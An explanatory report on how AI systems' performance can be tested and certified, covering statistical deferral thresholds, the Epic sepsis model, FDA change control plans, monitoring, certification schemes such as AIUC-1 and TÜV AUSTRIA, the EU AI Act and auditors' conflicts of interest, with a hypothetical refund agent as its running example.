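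*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) offers another bound, based on how far the inputs have moved and how sharply the model's output can change in response. It assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers has stayed the same, and it requires a proven limit on how sharply the output can change. Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a refund agent, where adding "not" to an email can reverse the right decision.

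### Thresholds for deferring to a person

An agent that defers difficult tasks needs a rule for recognising them, and a change of tasks can break that rule. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is good enough for a certified rule. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence score with each answer. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which has wrong options based on common misconceptions.

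To certify a threshold, the tester runs a model on 200 questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, the tester counts the answers at or above it and the errors among them, then computes the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate. The tester chooses the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the permitted error rate, and the model defers every question below it. Because each candidate is another chance to pass by luck, the tester divides the 5% chance of a false pass among them. With 20 candidates, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 24 mistakes (12%) to pass at a permitted error rate of 20%, and at most eight (4%) to pass at 10%.

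At the 20% limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task passed.

| Model and task | Questions answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In 19 of the 22 combinations, the model got more than 20% of all questions wrong, so it could pass only by identifying its wrong answers. The confidence scores were little help in doing this. A correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one at most 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the median score was between 80% and 100% in every combination, however inaccurate the model was.

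No combination passed at the 10% limit. Qwen2.5-14B's actual error rate on science was 8.1%, but 200 questions are too few to establish such a narrow margin. With 20 candidate thresholds, the model would need about 3,200 answered questions to have an 80% chance of passing. Priye and colleagues show that the number of cases needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. To certify each of 50 groups at a 10% limit with the same chance of success, a tester needs 450 accepted cases per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

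Luck also affects whether a model gets a certificate. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, but received no certificate even at 20%. A model with its error rate would make more than 24 mistakes in 200 questions about a quarter of the time.

Shen then applied thresholds from the science questions to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Three, including the two that exceeded it by about 30 points, had no certified threshold, so only the other two provide a fair test. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 21.3% of the questions it answered and Qwen2.5-7B on 30.8%. Qwen2.5-14B could meet the limit on the new task, but only with a threshold set on that task, which made it defer more than half of the questions.

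The pass rates come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't apply to current agents. A shop that starts selling plane tickets should still use graded ticket refunds to set its agent's deferral threshold again.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already used a model that was less accurate in practice than its published figure. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released the model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 patient stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

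Epic had reported that, 76% to 83% of the time, its sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. In Michigan, the figure was 63%. At the alert threshold examined there, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers traced the difference to the definition of success, not to Michigan's patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well by that definition while flagging cases clinicians already know about. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. A performance certificate would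 have had to state that definition, and hospitals could then have judged whether it suited them.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model also did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

The mix of patients can also change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered alerts rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were. The study didn't measure accuracy. Some of the increase was probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining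 patients were sicker.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, close to Epic's own figures. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

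The same study shows how people's adaptation can distort a later test. Its definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians ordered antibiotics and cultures. If an alert prompts them to order these, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the model looks more accurate. The researchers found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the switch, which is some reassurance. At the shop, clerks who have come to trust the agent might grade its borderline decisions more leniently, so graders shouldn't see which decisions are the agent's.

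### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that updates a medical device may need to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency has approved the change in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan should include the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* adds that the acceptance criteria must be fixed beforehand. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

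*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The manufacturer did not use any patient's data for both training and testing, and checked that the new version performed no worse than the original on any subgroup of patients.

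A plan for the refund agent might allow reworded instructions and newer models from the same supplier, as long as each change is tested on a fresh sample and stays within a 2% limit. The plan might also exclude any increase in the payment cap.

Such plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

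They are also harder to write for generative AI. The FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026. The paper is not guidance, and the agency accepted comments until 19 October, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA paper discusses monitoring the foundation model a device is built on as well as the device itself. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and British regulators are still working on their frameworks.

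### What should trigger a retest

A new model version should always trigger a retest, but other changes are easier to overlook. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, the logic that coordinates the steps, and user interfaces among the parts of a device that can change. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that a supplier may also update the underlying AI after the product is on sale. The shop's contract should therefore require a fixed version or advance notice of updates.

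A full retest after every edited instruction would mean grading the 2,620 requests calculated earlier for a 2% limit, which would take 218 hours. The shop can often save most of this time by running the old and new versions on the same fresh requests and grading only those on which they disagree.

Suppose the two versions disagree on 100 of 10,000 requests. Clerks review those 100 in about eight hours and find that only the new version was wrong on 40, only the old one on 50, and both on 10. The new version's failure rate is then about 0.1 percentage points lower, and with 95% confidence it is at most 0.06 points higher. The comparison measures only the change in failure rate, so the shop still needs the old version's certificate for the original rate. A rare serious failure also may not occur in 10,000 requests.

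An expiry date, like the retesting intervals in commercial schemes, catches slow changes that no single event reveals. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 did somewhat worse on those from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 later patients, it would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms. Yearly retesting would be frequent enough to catch drift that slow, but it would not have helped with the pandemic. For sudden changes, the certificate also needs a limit on the number of failures during use and a response agreed in advance for when that limit is reached.

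### How quickly monitoring works

Suppose clerks grade 100 randomly chosen requests a day, or 700 a week, and the agent's failure rate was 1.2% when it was certified. The shop orders a retest if a week's sample contains 17 or more failures.

| Failure rate now | Expected failures in a week's sample | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 8 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 14 | 24% |
| 3% | 21 | 84% |
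| 4% | 28 | 99% |

The shop would notice a large increase within a week or two. An increase to just over the 2% pass mark would take about a month to detect on average. The shop would have a false alarm about once every three years.

A rise in serious failures takes far longer to detect. At a rate of one in 100,000, one would appear in the daily sample about every 1,000 days. The shop therefore has to look for them in all its traffic, through customers' complaints and banks' reports, which come late and miss some cases. Even if it learned of every one, it would expect ten in 100 days at the certified rate and 20 if the rate doubled. An alarm set at 19 failures in that period would rarely go off by mistake, but it would miss a doubling 38% of the time. Whatever the count, a single serious failure with a cause that the certificate's test didn't cover is enough reason to retest.

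Priye and colleagues found that monitoring can be slow to detect even changes that are not especially rare. When the requests stayed the same, 2,000 checks detected a mild change in the models' accuracy only 11.3% of the time.

Signals that need no grading are faster, though less specific. Michigan's nurses noticed the surge in sepsis alerts before anyone had measured accuracy. The shop can watch its mix of requests, the share the agent defers and the total it pays out, and have clerks grade more cases when one of these changes.

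### Certifying the system or its process of change

Some specialists think a one-off certificate makes no sense for a system that keeps changing. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that traditional validation assumes an unchanging product and is insufficient for AI, so regulators should approve how manufacturers make changes. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, the FDA went further in a pilot programme that began in 2017, which offered faster reviews to developers who demonstrated organisational excellence.

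Nessler and colleagues want a new test after every change because a careful developer can still release a bad version. Change control plans don't really show that a good process is enough, since the Fibresolve update had to pass its own test. The plans remove the need for another regulatory decision, but the manufacturer still has to produce evidence for each version.

For ordinary failures, the dispute is therefore mostly about cost, and paired comparisons can make frequent updates affordable. For serious failures, the dispute is about time, because showing that they occur less than once in 100,000 requests takes 30 days of traffic without one. If the vendor updates the agent every two weeks, no version will be in use long enough to be tested directly to that standard. The certifier could approve the vendor's process, but its confidence in each new version would rest on judgement. It would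 have firmer grounds for certifying safeguards that the updates don't change, such as a rule that sends refunds only to the card used for the order.

The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for frequent, reversible errors, which monitoring catches within weeks, but not for rare, irreversible ones, which would harm patients or customers during the months it takes to notice them.

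The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA considers it impractical to test every conceivable input. A doctor's licence covers decades of further learning, but a doctor's habits change gradually. A supplier can replace the model in every hospital overnight, and the new model may fail on cases that the old one handled well.

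## What existing schemes certify

A vendor that wants to reassure shops about its refund agent can already buy several kinds of certificate. Some cover how the vendor manages AI, others cover the agent's safeguards, and a few rest on measurements of how well the system works. Good management and safeguards don't guarantee that the agent works well. Suppose a shop accepts errors in at most 2% of refunds. The vendor keeps careful records, has a plan for incidents, and uses software that blocks any payment above €500, but the agent gets 4% of refunds wrong, all of them under €500. The vendor deserves the management and safeguard certificates even though its agent exceeds the shop's error limit.

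### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Aprio (2026), an accounting firm that sells audits against the standard, describes it as requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to oversee its AI. An auditor can certify an organisation without measuring how often any of its products fail.

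National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, check the firms that issue certificates for the standard. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes another standard, which sets out what those firms must do to show they are competent and impartial. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

The best argument for certifying a process is that, with general-purpose systems, a certifier can't honestly vouch for anything else. People give a general assistant tasks that nobody has listed, and its developer may replace the model several times a year. A measured failure rate would describe a small part of its use and could be out of date within weeks. An audit of how the developer tests, releases and monitors its models is still relevant when the next version arrives.

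The argument is convincing for the company that develops the underlying model, but much less so for the shop, which uses the model for refunds and can draw a random sample of refund requests whatever else the model can do. Two vendors could also follow identical procedures while one sells an agent that fails on 1% of requests and the other sells one that fails on 5%. A management certificate is more useful as evidence that the vendor will announce model changes, keep logs and respond when customers report errors. A performance certificate depends on the vendor doing all three after the test.

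### Certifying the safeguards

AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, applies to individual agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an analysis by a cybersecurity executive, counts more than 50 controls (safeguards or procedures an auditor can look for). They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited audit firms, auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts.

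AIUC describes how its controls would apply to an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool in its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the rate or value of its transactions, and a record of its tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its intended scope.

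These limits protect well against serious failures. Like the shop's payment cap, they apply to every request, including fraudulent ones and kinds nobody thought to sample, which random testing can easily miss.

However, none of these controls measures how often the agent pays €40 when it owes €60. By the zero-failure rule, passing 3,000 requests drawn at random from the shop's own would support a failure limit of one in 1,000. Passing 3,000 hostile tests supports no particular failure rate for those requests, because the tests aren't a random sample of them. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit AIUC-1, explains that the test scenarios come from real incidents. Their frequencies therefore reflect what has gone wrong elsewhere and what the testers chose to include.

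AIUC-1 comes closest to measuring ordinary performance in its control on hallucinations, which are claims that a model invents. According to an unofficial copy in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, the control requires outside testing at least every three months for agents that produce text or speech. The testers use a taxonomy of risks to decide what to test. This is a sensible way to cover every important kind of error, but a taxonomy doesn't record how often each kind occurs, so the results don't estimate how often customers will encounter errors such as an invented refund policy.

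In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC also says that an assurance conclusion should include the exact system and its permitted uses, the tests, the findings and limitations, the remaining risks, the accountable decision-maker and the changes that call for a new assessment. These items resemble the parts of a performance certificate. AIUC also agrees that assessing the model alone can't establish whether a deployed agent is under adequate control. The supporting evidence may include acceptance criteria and test results, but AIUC doesn't ask for a random sample or a confidence level. It leaves the final decision about acceptable risk to the institution that uses the agent.

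An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and keeping it requires technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by a company that sells a customer-service agent. A vendor that updates its agent every two weeks would release about six versions between tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC's own list of changes that should trigger a reassessment is much stricter than a fixed schedule. It includes new models, prompts, tools and permissions, a different customer population, and a change in the data the system receives.

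In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which has a long history in auditing. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The partnership could bring more auditors and stricter professional rules to the field, but even a well-conducted review of business risk can leave out the failure rate.

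### Certifying measured performance

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company that employs one of Nessler's co-authors, has the scheme closest to a performance certificate. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) introduced the company's first audit catalogue. The catalogue covered software security, data protection and ethics as well as performance, but only for low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. In 2023, Nessler and colleagues described the resulting certificate as the only one on the market that covered the quality of the final product as well as its development. This is the seller's own claim, although it matches what the other schemes described here offered at the time.

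The company has since extended the catalogue and built it around the three elements that Nessler and colleagues require. The minimum performance requirements reflect the business purpose and the law as well as the risk analysis. The tests have to confirm that the system meets all of them at a significance level chosen in advance, which can be stricter for critical requirements.

An application that has to be right more than 90% of the time doesn't pass if it gets 94 out of 100 cases right, because a system that is right exactly 90% of the time would do at least that well in about 12% of tests. It does pass with 188 out of 200, the same proportion, because that chance falls to about 3%.

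TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have also found mistakes that a review of management procedures could easily miss. Some developers tested on too few cases to support their claims. Others intended to sell a product throughout Europe but tested it only on data from German-speaking countries. Still others put images from the same video into both the training and test data.

An update to the model invalidates its test results, but testing each new version increases the chance that a bad one will eventually pass. TÜV AUSTRIA proposes fixed sequence testing, in which the certifier tests the versions in order, each at the full 5% significance level, and stops permanently when one fails. The first bad version has at most a 5% chance of passing, and later versions are tested only if it passes, so the chance of ever approving a bad version is at most 5%.

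Ending the sequence after one failure would be harsh for a product with frequent updates. A variant called the fallback procedure reserves part of the 5% for later versions. For example, the certifier could allow 2.5% for the first version and set aside 1.25% for the second. If the first passes, the second is tested at the combined 3.75%. If the first fails, the second is tested at only 1.25% and therefore needs stronger evidence to pass.

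The scheme's main weakness is that outsiders can see little of it. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the catalogue is not public, so other auditors can't use it. The certificate's name also doesn't show whether the system had to be right 90% or 99.9% of the time, so a buyer needs to see the sampling procedure, the requirements and the results. As of 2025, TÜV AUSTRIA's approach was not part of an accredited certification scheme and did not count as the official assessment under the EU AI Act.

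Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, took a broader and more open approach. Its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, including reliability, fairness and transparency, and then into risk areas with their own criteria. It leaves ordinary software matters such as code quality to existing standards. The guideline is public, and an assessor can use its structure to work out suitable criteria for a medical scanner or a refund agent. This flexibility makes results hard to compare, because two applications can meet their criteria with very different failure rates. A report based on the guideline could contain everything a performance certificate needs if the assessor chose to require it.

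BSI, the British standards body, launched an assessment of language-model applications in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the assessment tests the finished application, with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails. The tests can measure whether answers are correct, factually consistent, relevant or toxic, and how good summaries are. These results are much closer to what the shop wants to know than an audit of the vendor's procedures.

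BSI says its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* uses "defined, measurable criteria" and realistic use cases. It names no pass mark, sampling rule or confidence level, so the shop would have to settle these in its contract. The customer receives an independent evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement. BSI launched a separate assessment of product risk management at the same time, and customers who pass that one receive a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. A vendor with a BSI badge may therefore have shown that it manages risks well without showing how often its product fails.

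### The schemes compared

In the table, "not published" means the issuer's public description omits the information. The last row covers certificates that outside assessors issue under the EU AI Act.

| Scheme | What it covers | Task distribution | Pass mark | Random sampling | Confidence level | Serious failures | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV AUSTRIA Trusted AI | Development and measured performance of an application | Yes, with a sampling procedure | Yes, set for each application | Yes | Yes, set in advance | Stricter requirements where the risk analysis calls for them | When the model changes; fixed period not published |
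| Fraunhofer catalogue | Trustworthiness of an application | Depends on the assessment | Set for each application | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | Criteria for each risk area | It is a guide for assessors and has no expiry rule of its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No | No failure limit | No | No | Company must assess risks and impacts | Usually after three years, with yearly audits |
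| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and resistance to attack | No; scenarios come from incidents | Failure limit not published | No | Not published | Limits on tools and transactions, tests of unauthorised actions | After 12 months, with tests every three months |
| BSI performance assessment | Measured performance of a language-model application | Realistic uses; frequencies not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Can test for toxic output; separate limit not published | Not published |
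| EU AI Act | A high-risk system's compliance with the law | Representative data, but no sampling procedure | Chosen by the provider | No | No | Risk management required | After four or five years at most, or on a substantial change |

Only TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme requires all four statistical parts, and a buyer has to ask what values it used.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level,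 as Levy and Perl found.

For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, need an outside assessor called a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. The notified body examines the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. It must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure.

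Companies are selling assessments ahead of these rules. Biometric Update reports that BSI is running its biometric scheme as a pilot while it seeks designation as a notified body. DEKRA, a German testing company, has accreditation from the Dutch authorities for the same work but has not announced its designation. Until a company is a notified body, its assessment helps a provider prepare for the official one but can't replace it.

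Nessler and colleagues strongly criticised the draft Act in 2023, arguing that its drafters and the European standards committees had dismissed real guarantees of how AI systems function as unrealistic and too complex. They thought that a conformity assessment without such guarantees would create false trust. They wanted statistical testing on random samples to be the mandatory core of the assessment, which would have brought TÜV AUSTRIA more customers.

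The final text addresses only part of this criticism. Article 9 requires providers to test systems before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set beforehand. These thresholds resemble a pass mark, but the provider chooses them, and the Commission's original 2021 proposal already had similar wording. Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose but doesn't specify how to select the data. Neither article requires independent random samples or a stated confidence level. A provider could comply by testing a system on 100 well-chosen cases and declaring the observed accuracy.

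The Act's defenders can reply that a law for everything from hiring software to border control shouldn't contain statistical formulas. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, so a standard that demanded random sampling and confidence limits could address most of the criticism without any change to the law. But the standards missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The requirements for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

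### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A certificate can be misleading even when its standard is sound, because the vendor decides which system the auditor examines. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can choose which agent, tools and data flows the assessment covers. The vendor of the refund agent could get certification for a version that only drafts payments, then sell shops one that also sends them. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, recommends that companies with several agents start with the riskiest, but buyers can't tell from the badge whether a company did so.

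The scope of a certificate can be easier to overlook when its holder is well known. CFO Dive reports that KPMG received an AIUC-1 certificate for one agent, which interviews the firm's own professionals to collect their expertise. The certificate doesn't cover any other uses the firm might have for AI. KPMG's representative cautioned that it was evidence of rigour and didn't eliminate risk.

The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. If one firm is known for asking difficult questions, the vendor can go to another. Sensiba lists five other firms in the market, including BDO and Grant Thornton. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

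Accountants can reply that a licensing system enforces their independence, as Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators* points out. An accountant who signs a false report can lose the right to practise, a far greater loss than losing one client. This threat works best when someone can later prove that a report was wrong. If a certificate contains no failure rate, a customer who suffers many wrong refunds has nothing to compare them with. Zeltser also warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on companies' security controls that the AICPA itself governs.

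AIUC is less independent than an ordinary auditor. It wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and accredits the audit firms. Schellman explains that AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps before it tests their systems, while Schellman acts only as an assessor. Fixing faults before a test is useful to customers, but advising vendors on their safeguards gives AIUC a reason to find that those safeguards work, and vendors may learn what the tests will cover.

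Much of the public evidence about AIUC-1 also comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. Fieldguide (2026) announced that its agents had received the certificate and quoted the head of Schellman, its auditor, praising the rigour of the testing. The announcement also quotes AIUC's co-founder, who notes that Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that BSI sells this certificate as well as its own assessments. Praise from a company that earns money from a scheme is weak evidence that the scheme works, though these interests don't make the tests bad.

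Buyers may not press vendors much to choose the stricter kind of assessment. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. If any outside validation increases trust, a vendor has little reason to pay for an assessment it might fail. The shop can change this incentive by choosing the tester itself and specifying in its contract the system, the requests to sample and the failure limit.

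### When the certifier also sells insurance

AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, which critics see as a further conflict of interest, since every certificate creates a potential customer. According to Zeltser, the founders reply that insurance instead discourages lax certification, because AIUC loses money when a bad agent it has certified and insured fails. Credit-rating agencies had no such stake in their ratings.

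This argument is good for frequent, moderately large losses. An insurer that covers many agents will receive claims every month, so it will soon notice if certified agents cost more than it expected, and can then tighten the tests or raise premiums. It also learns about failures in real use that no test included. If it published its claims per million requests, buyers would have some of the performance data that the certificate lacks. Most wrong refunds of €10 would still be missing from that figure, because few customers insure against losses that small.

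The argument is much weaker for rare, large losses. Suppose the certifier of the vendor whose agent serves 500 shops also insures all of them, for a premium of €2,000 a year per shop, or €1 million in total. A fault that hits every shop at once would cost €10,000 per shop, or €5 million. The certifier expects such a fault once in 20 years, at an average cost of €250,000 a year. But its tests were lax, and the true frequency is once in five years. The average cost is then €1 million a year, as much as it collects in premiums.

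Even so, the insurer has a 55% chance of having no such loss in its first three years. If its estimate had been right, the chance would have been 86%. Three years without a loss are therefore only weak evidence that a certifier is careful rather than lax. By then, the insurer has collected €3 million and can cite a perfect record when it sells the next certificate.

The insurer also doesn't bear all the harm. If its policies pay at most €4,000 per shop, the shared fault costs it €2 million and leaves the shops with the other €3 million. It may pass part of its share to reinsurers. Policies can exclude certain losses, and a customer whose home address has leaked may never make a claim. An insurer wants its premiums to cover the losses it has agreed to pay, so it can protect itself with caps and exclusions without making the agent safer.

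Insurance works least well when many certified agents depend on the same model. One faulty update could then cause claims from several vendors' customers on the same day. AIUC itself urges financial institutions and regulators to track how many organisations rely on a common model or platform. If the claims exceed an insurer's funds, it goes bankrupt and its owners lose only what they invested. Customers bear the remaining losses, so the risk of even larger claims gives the insurer no further reason to test carefully.
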